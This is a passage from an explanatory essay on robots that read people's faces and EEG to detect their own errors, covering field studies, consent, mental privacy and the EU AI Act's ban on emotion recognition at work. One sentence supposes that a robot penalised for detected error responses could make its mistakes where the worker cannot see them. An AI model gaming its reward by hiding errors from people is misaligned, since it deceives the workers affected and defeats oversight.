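In *Longitudinal Evolution of Coachees’ Behavioural Responses to Interaction Ruptures*, Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues (2023) studied a robotic well-being coach at a technology company. Once a week for four weeks, 26 employees spent about ten minutes with one of two small robots, doing exercises such as recalling good memories. The robot followed a script and could detect only when the person had stopped speaking, so it sometimes interrupted or responded inappropriately. A member of the research team marked these mistakes, and any signs of awkwardness, in the videos of 23 people.

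| Median share of the session | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot mistakes | 16% | 6% |
| User awkwardness | 14% | 3% |
| Either of these | 20% | 7% |

People also raised their upper lips less by the last week, which Spitale and colleagues interpret as less suspicion. They smiled less too. The researchers had noticed that laughter in these sessions showed discomfort more often than enjoyment, which is another reason not to treat a smile as approval.

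Awkwardness fell by about 79%, but the robot's mistakes also fell, by about 63%, so people had less to react to. Because awkwardness fell somewhat more steeply, people may also have learned what to expect from the robot, and one participant did seem to get used to its slow responses. However, the exercise changed every week and participants found the last one the hardest, so their faces may have changed because they were thinking. The same person also marked both the mistakes and the awkwardness, and may have been more likely to see awkwardness after noticing a mistake.

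The averages don't show that some people reacted by withdrawing. One person stopped answering the robot's questions in the third and fourth weeks, and another seemed to share less after the robot interrupted. A system that detects expressive faces would probably miss both reactions.

The automatic detector in *VITA*, a later version of the coach, reported no mistakes or awkwardness during a real-world trial. In interviews, however, some participants said that the robot had interrupted them or taken too long to respond. The researchers then checked five randomly chosen video clips and found some of the same problems, though milder than in the earlier study. The robot had improved, but the detector may also have failed to adapt to the new setting. Its output alone could not show whether the robot had made no mistakes or the detector had missed them.

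### EEG outside the laboratory

No published study appears to have used wearable EEG to record people's reactions to a robot in a public place or an ordinary workplace. *Social Neuroergonomics*, an article on brain research with robots and other machines, lists moving from the laboratory to natural settings as one of the field's open challenges. *NOIR 2.0* (2025) used brain signals to direct a robot in household tasks such as pouring tea, but its only participant sat still in a secluded room and watched the robot on a screen.

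The closest evidence comes from driving experiments. In *EEG-based decoding of error-related brain activity in a real-world driving task* (Zhang, Chavarriaga and Khaliliardali, 2015), people drove a real car and saw a directional cue before intersections. A decoder used their EEG to classify whether the cue matched the turn they intended, with 68% accuracy. This is close to the 69% for NAO's head turns, but the tasks differ too much to compare directly.

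Another driving experiment compared expected and unexpected messages from a car, but found no effect. Anne-Marie Brouwer and colleagues describe it in the programme of NAT17 (2017), a conference on technology that adapts to brain signals. Fifteen people drove round a track in a car that could brake automatically. Before each trial, a voice told them whether to wish for strong or soft braking. When they switched on the system, the car announced which kind it would perform. The announcement contradicted the wish in 60 of 300 trials.

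Brouwer and colleagues found no difference in brain activity, heart rate or eye signals between announcements that matched the braking drivers had been told to wish for and announcements that contradicted it. They could tell from the EEG with 63% accuracy whether the car had announced strong or soft braking. Heart rate rose and blinks became longer before strong braking, but only in the first half of the trials, as *Physiological Effects of Adaptive Cruise Control Behaviour in Real Driving* (2017) also reports. Brouwer and colleagues suggest that the strength of the braking mattered more to drivers than whether it matched the instruction. The drivers had not chosen the wish, so they may not have formed a strong expectation. A person who asks a robot for coffee has more at stake and might respond more clearly if it brings water.

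EEG equipment is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Zander, Andreessen and colleagues tested a cap with 16 dry electrodes on ten people in a parked car with the engine running (*Evaluation of a Dry EEG System for Application of Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, 2017). Electrical interference from the car was insignificant, and the signal was good enough for standard analysis. But movements typical of driving shifted the electrodes considerably, and the cap became much less comfortable during a session of more than two hours. A customer leaning in to inspect a coffee machine could cause similar shifts.

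A harder problem is the small number of errors. *Getting closer to social interactions using electroencephalography in developmental cognitive neuroscience* notes that mobile EEG studies usually measure brain rhythms instead of responses to particular events, because enough events are hard to collect in real life. Ehrlich and Cheng had about 159 wrong head turns per person to train and test their decoder. In three weeks, the coffee robot made fewer errors than it had customers, and the coders had to estimate from video when each error became visible. Even if every customer had worn an EEG cap, there would not have been enough data to train a decoder for any one of them. The decoder would have to be trained on data from other people or from the laboratory.

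## Consent, mental privacy and the law

People usually protect their privacy by choosing what to say. They can ignore a survey, as most of the coffee robot's customers did, but they have little control over a surprise response that begins within half a second.

### Agreeing to something unknown

A system can also provoke such responses on purpose, which Krol and Zander (2019) call cognitive probing in *Cognitive and Affective Probing for Neuroergonomics*. The system takes an action, or uses one it was going to take anyway, to learn from the person's brain response. Krol and Zander warn that probes can be hidden and that people may be unable to suppress their responses. A delivery robot that goes through the lobby to find out who expected it there would be probing in much the same way. People who had agreed to let the robot detect its mistakes might not have agreed to have their beliefs tested.

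In the cursor experiment mentioned earlier, Zander, Krol and colleagues (2016) used a series of probes to model the operator's cognition, "even without that person being aware of it" (*Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control*). If a system chooses each probe based on earlier responses, a consent form can describe the sensors and the purpose but cannot list everything the probes will reveal.

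A recording can also serve purposes that nobody mentioned when it was made. EEG can reveal private information that has nothing to do with the robot. Error responses weaken when people are bored, so a company that kept recordings to improve its robot could later use them to check which workers had been paying attention.

Consent means less when people could lose something by refusing. Krol and Zander point out that managers prescribe the hardware and software their employees use. A worker who is free to refuse an EEG cap may still worry that refusing will affect their next contract. Someone who needs a robot arm to eat may have to accept whatever sensors come with it.

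The system may also be wrong about whether a person was surprised. The decoder for NAO's head turns misclassified about three in ten of them, and someone wrongly recorded as surprised has no easy way to show the error.

### The case for reading reactions

Asking people for feedback has drawbacks too. For example, a worker holding a heavy part with both hands can't press a button. Krol and Zander expect that systems which learn from brain responses could be more cooperative and make people more productive and satisfied. They have a commercial interest in the technology. According to the conference programme NAT26 (2026), Krol is co-founder and research director of Zander Labs, which develops passive brain-computer interfaces.

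People who cannot speak or move well enough to correct a robot themselves benefit most from having it respond to their brain signals. Without this, its mistakes continue until a carer notices. Most other people could correct the robot with a button or a spoken word, which would be less intrusive. When the robot arm read people's faces and speech as they built a bench, it still relied on their own reports for most of the errors it caught.

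A cap could detect a reaction without sending the brain recording anywhere. The decoder for NAO's head turns only had to calculate a weighted sum. A small chip inside the cap could do this and send the robot only an alarm.

### Conditions, bans and new rights

Krol and Zander would allow probing under strict conditions. The person who produced the data should own it, receive full disclosure and give informed consent. They want employees to control access both to single responses and to the models built from many of them. They also want regulation in place to prevent unauthorised access before anyone uses probes at work.

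They are more doubtful about systems that influence emotions. Such a system would need a mechanism to stop it driving someone's emotions to extremes, and they call for open debate on whether workplaces should allow emotional manipulation at all. The question could arise even for a robot that only tries to avoid error responses. If it is penalized for every response detected, it could reduce the penalties by making fewer mistakes or by making them where the worker cannot see them.

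The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, rejects all emotion recognition at work and in schools. Its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act*, written for the Dutch data protection authority, calls these systems categorically flawed and compares their use to mass surveillance. EPIC criticises the assumption that particular facial expressions correspond closely to particular emotions in every culture. The evidence on surprised faces supports this criticism, which applies less directly to ErrPs, although their meaning is also disputed. A more accurate decoder would weaken the objection but make surveillance more effective.

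*Identifying Criteria for the Evaluation of the Implications of Brain Reading* (Mecacci and Haselager, 2017) offers ethicists and policy makers tools for judging how brain reading affects mental privacy. For robots, an obvious thing to check is whether the reading can be hidden. People notice when they are wearing an EEG cap, but a camera may look like an ordinary part of the robot. Faces may therefore be easier to read without consent than brain activity, even if people find brain reading more alarming.

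Scholars disagree about whether the law needs new "neurorights", human rights that specifically protect the mind and brain. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed several in 2017, including a right to mental privacy and a right to mental integrity, which protects people from interference they have not consented to. In *The Right to Mental Integrity*, Cassinadri (2025) expands their definition of mental integrity and considers how far the right should reach when a device has become part of a person's thinking. A decoder that only reads a response mainly raises questions of privacy. Probing is harder to classify because the system also acts on the person to produce the response.

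In *Forensic Brain-Reading and Mental Privacy in European Human Rights Law*, Ligthart, Douglas and colleagues (2020) argue that Europe does not need an additional right against brain reading. They think courts could develop a right to mental privacy from existing human rights, but that a detailed account of what those rights mean for particular technologies is still missing. They write about criminal justice, where the state reads people's brains. The dispute may matter less than it seems for a factory worker, because neither a new right nor an existing one would by itself determine how long an employer may keep a list of alarms.

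### Does EU law cover surprise?

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Emotion recognition in other places is not automatically illegal, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *Red Lines under EU AI Act*.

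The EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law, lists surprise as an example of such an emotion. Detecting a visible expression does not count unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A camera that counts raised eyebrows therefore meets the definition only if it also infers from them that a worker is surprised.

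The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* also list EEG as a source of biometric data, along with eye tracking, heartbeats and the way people walk. Unlike under the EU's general data protection law, the data need not be capable of identifying anyone. A system that infers surprise from a worker's brain activity therefore falls under the Act's ban unless an exception applies.

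A developer might reply that its decoder detects a "perceived error", which is a judgement about the robot and not an emotion. The guidelines offer some support for this, because they allow a university to track where students look during an online exam as long as the system does not also detect emotions such as anxiety. The developer could argue that a decoder trained only to tell right reaches from wrong ones is similar.

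A company that relies on the label "perceived error" to keep its decoder outside the ban on inferring emotions is taking a risk, at least until a court considers such decoders. The European Commission wants the term "emotions" read broadly and says that nobody should get around the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. The brain response is also partly a response to surprise, whatever the output is called. An EUobserver article argues that the Act's inconsistent use of "detect", "identify" and "infer" could let companies claim that their systems do not infer emotions. The Commission's guidelines close part of this gap by treating identification as covered, but they do not discuss decoders for perceived errors.

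Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions, but the Commission's guidelines extend it to intentions, so the ban may also cover systems that have little to do with emotion. Ehrlich and colleagues' decoder, which predicted from EEG whether a person was about to take over control from a robot, arguably infers an intention. A program that predicts from a worker's gaze which tool they will ask for arguably does too. A ban on the gaze program would be surprising, since the program helps the worker and reveals little that a colleague could not see.

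*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (European Commission, 2025) states that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

### The exceptions and the new dates

The Commission interprets both exceptions narrowly. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not property. Therapeutic uses must involve approved medical devices, and general monitoring of stress or well-being does not qualify. An employer must also consider whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose, and may not use the data for anything else. In an example relevant to factories, the Commission says employers may not measure boredom unless a lack of concentration would be specifically dangerous, as with hazardous machines or chemicals.

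Emotion recognition that is not banned is "high-risk" under the Act and carries further duties, such as human oversight. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates below for high-risk systems come from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

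| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, including biometric ones | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

A café that reads its customers' emotions must therefore tell them so and comply with data protection and consumer law, but most of the Act's stricter duties will not apply to it until December 2027.

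### Neural data in other laws

UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and transparency, and warns against using neurotechnology at work to monitor productivity or build profiles of employees.

In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Colorado requires consent for sensitive data, but its definition covers neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone, so data from a decoder that only detects error responses might not be covered. California's definition has no such condition, but it excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, so it covers EEG recordings but not inferences from a person's face. California also lets people limit certain uses of sensitive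 data instead of requiring consent beforehand.

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In August 2023, its Supreme Court ruled on a complaint by Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought an EEG headset from Emotiv. The company had kept his brain data and defended its use of anonymised data for research. The court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and held that research required specific consent, which buying and using the headset did not provide. A robot maker could face the same objection if it collected error responses to correct a robot arm and then reused them to develop other products.

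### A factory arm that reads a worker's EEG

Suppose a car plant in the EU gives a worker a cap that detects surprise at the movements of a robot arm. The Commission explicitly counts factories as workplaces. Whether the system is legal then depends mainly on what the plant does with the signal:

| Use of the signal | Probable position under the ban |
|---|---|
| Teaching the arm to work more efficiently | Banned |
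| Finding out which workers are bored | Banned, apart from specific dangers |
| Stopping the arm before it injures someone | Allowed only if necessary and proportionate |
| Any of these, with a decoder for "perceived error" | Unsettled |

The worker's consent would not make the first use legal, because the ban has no exception for consent. The plant would be training a machine, so its use differs from an example in the guidelines that allows a call centre to use emotion recognition for an employee's own training. In that example, the results must not reach the personnel department or affect the employee's job.

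The safety exception would also be difficult to use. The continuous decoder that Lopes-Dias and colleagues tested missed 30% of errors and typically took about three quarters of a second to detect the others. An arm moving at one metre per second would travel about 75 centimetres in that time. A light barrier or a pressure sensor that stops the arm would probably protect the worker better, without recording brain activity. EEG might qualify for the exception if it detected a danger that such sensors miss, but the plant would have to show this.

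Even then, the European Commission says that employers must consult workers or their representatives where employment law requires it, and that data protection law will also require consent. Individual countries may set stricter rules to protect workers.

According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the new regulation moves machinery towards its own sectoral rules to avoid overlaps with the AI Act. It is not obvious which of the Act's duties would still apply directly to a decoder built into the arm as a safety component.

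### A café robot that films faces

*Signal or 'Noise'* needed consent from people who might walk past its coffee robot, stop for a moment or bring friends. The researchers taped off an area around the robot and put up signs beside it and on the doors to the hallway, explaining what they recorded. Stepping over the tape showed that a person was willing to be recorded. Customers then gave explicit consent on the touch screen before they could order, and the researchers kept only recordings that had a completed consent form.

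The robot had to detect when somebody arrived, so the system observed people before they could consent. A separate camera detected arrivals by measuring changes in depth, and the system did not store its video. A webcam monitored the robot's working area for hands. Two other cameras and a microphone recorded the data for the study.

This design is more careful than a single sign at the till, but it works less well for people outside the tape. In 15% of the interactions, customers talked to passers-by when no error was happening, and the microphone could pick up the replies. The researchers excluded passers-by from the speech analysis, but this did not prevent them from being recorded. The cameras also had a wide field of view so they could film groups, and may have caught people in the background. Someone who only wanted to get down the hallway could do little to avoid being recorded except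 take another route.

Groups raise a similar problem, because the paper describes one touch screen for groups of up to seven and does not explain how each member gave explicit consent on it. Some customers read the consent forms after they had agreed and ordered, while the robot was making repeated mistakes. This may have been a second reading, but it suggests that customers do not always read a consent form carefully before agreeing to it.

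Human coders interpreted the videos, so the study did not use AI to infer emotions. The AI Act also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. A café chain that automated the coders' work in the EU could not rely on either point. It could read its customers' faces without breaking the workplace ban, because the Commission says the ban does not cover customers. But its staff would also be on camera, so the chain would need safeguards to avoid screening them and to make sure the system did not harm them.

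The robot's legal position would be less certain if the chain moved it from the street to a university hallway. A student buying coffee is a customer, but the ban applies to education institutions, and the Commission interprets that term broadly. A university that ran the robot itself would take a greater legal risk than a café off campus.

The café would have to inform people no later than when the system first observes them, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* lists a game that captures a player's expressions as an example of a system covered by this duty. According to the draft guidance summarised in McCann FitzGerald's *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations*, the duty would still apply if the café saved the video and analysed it at night. Signs on the doors, like those in the coffee study, would help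 to inform passers-by in time. This part of the Act requires the café only to inform people, not to get their consent.

### Safeguards and what they cost

A switch that stops the robot from reading these signals is the simplest protection. It helps only if the robot still works without them and a supervisor cannot hold it against anyone who uses the switch. A person who cannot press a switch would need another way to operate it, or a carer who knows when they want privacy. Using the switch does not undo what the robot has learned. If it has adapted its movements to one worker's reactions, the company would have to retrain it or restore an earlier version.

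Processing the signals on the device keeps raw recordings out of a company's cloud. But in a factory the employer usually owns the device, so the worker gains little privacy unless the employer cannot read the results either. The maker also loses recordings it could use to improve the decoder, which needs data from many people to work for new users without much calibration. Some people could volunteer their recordings under a separate consent form that covers only that use.

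A system could go further and keep only the alarm, deleting the EEG recording. Two seconds of EEG from 27 channels, sampled a thousand times a second, contain 54,000 measurements, whereas an alarm is a single yes or no. Deleting the recording prevents anyone from searching it later for other information. But it also makes it much harder for engineers to find out why the decoder raised a false alarm and for workers to challenge one.

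Alarms can still be revealing if the system stores them with a name and a time. A supervisor might take a falling number of alarms as a sign of boredom when the robot had improved. The company could instead record how often each robot action caused an alarm, without noting who was watching. The robot could then still learn which movements surprise people in general, but not what a particular person expects.

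A deliberate override lets people correct the decoder. The robot arm that asked whether everything was going to plan had a mild version of this, since people could answer that nothing was wrong. But each correction takes effort, and someone who has to make one every few minutes might prefer to leave the cap off and report the robot's mistakes with a button. If a person can make only one slow, tiring movement, the designer should probably reserve it for stopping the robot and accept that some false alarms will go uncorrected.
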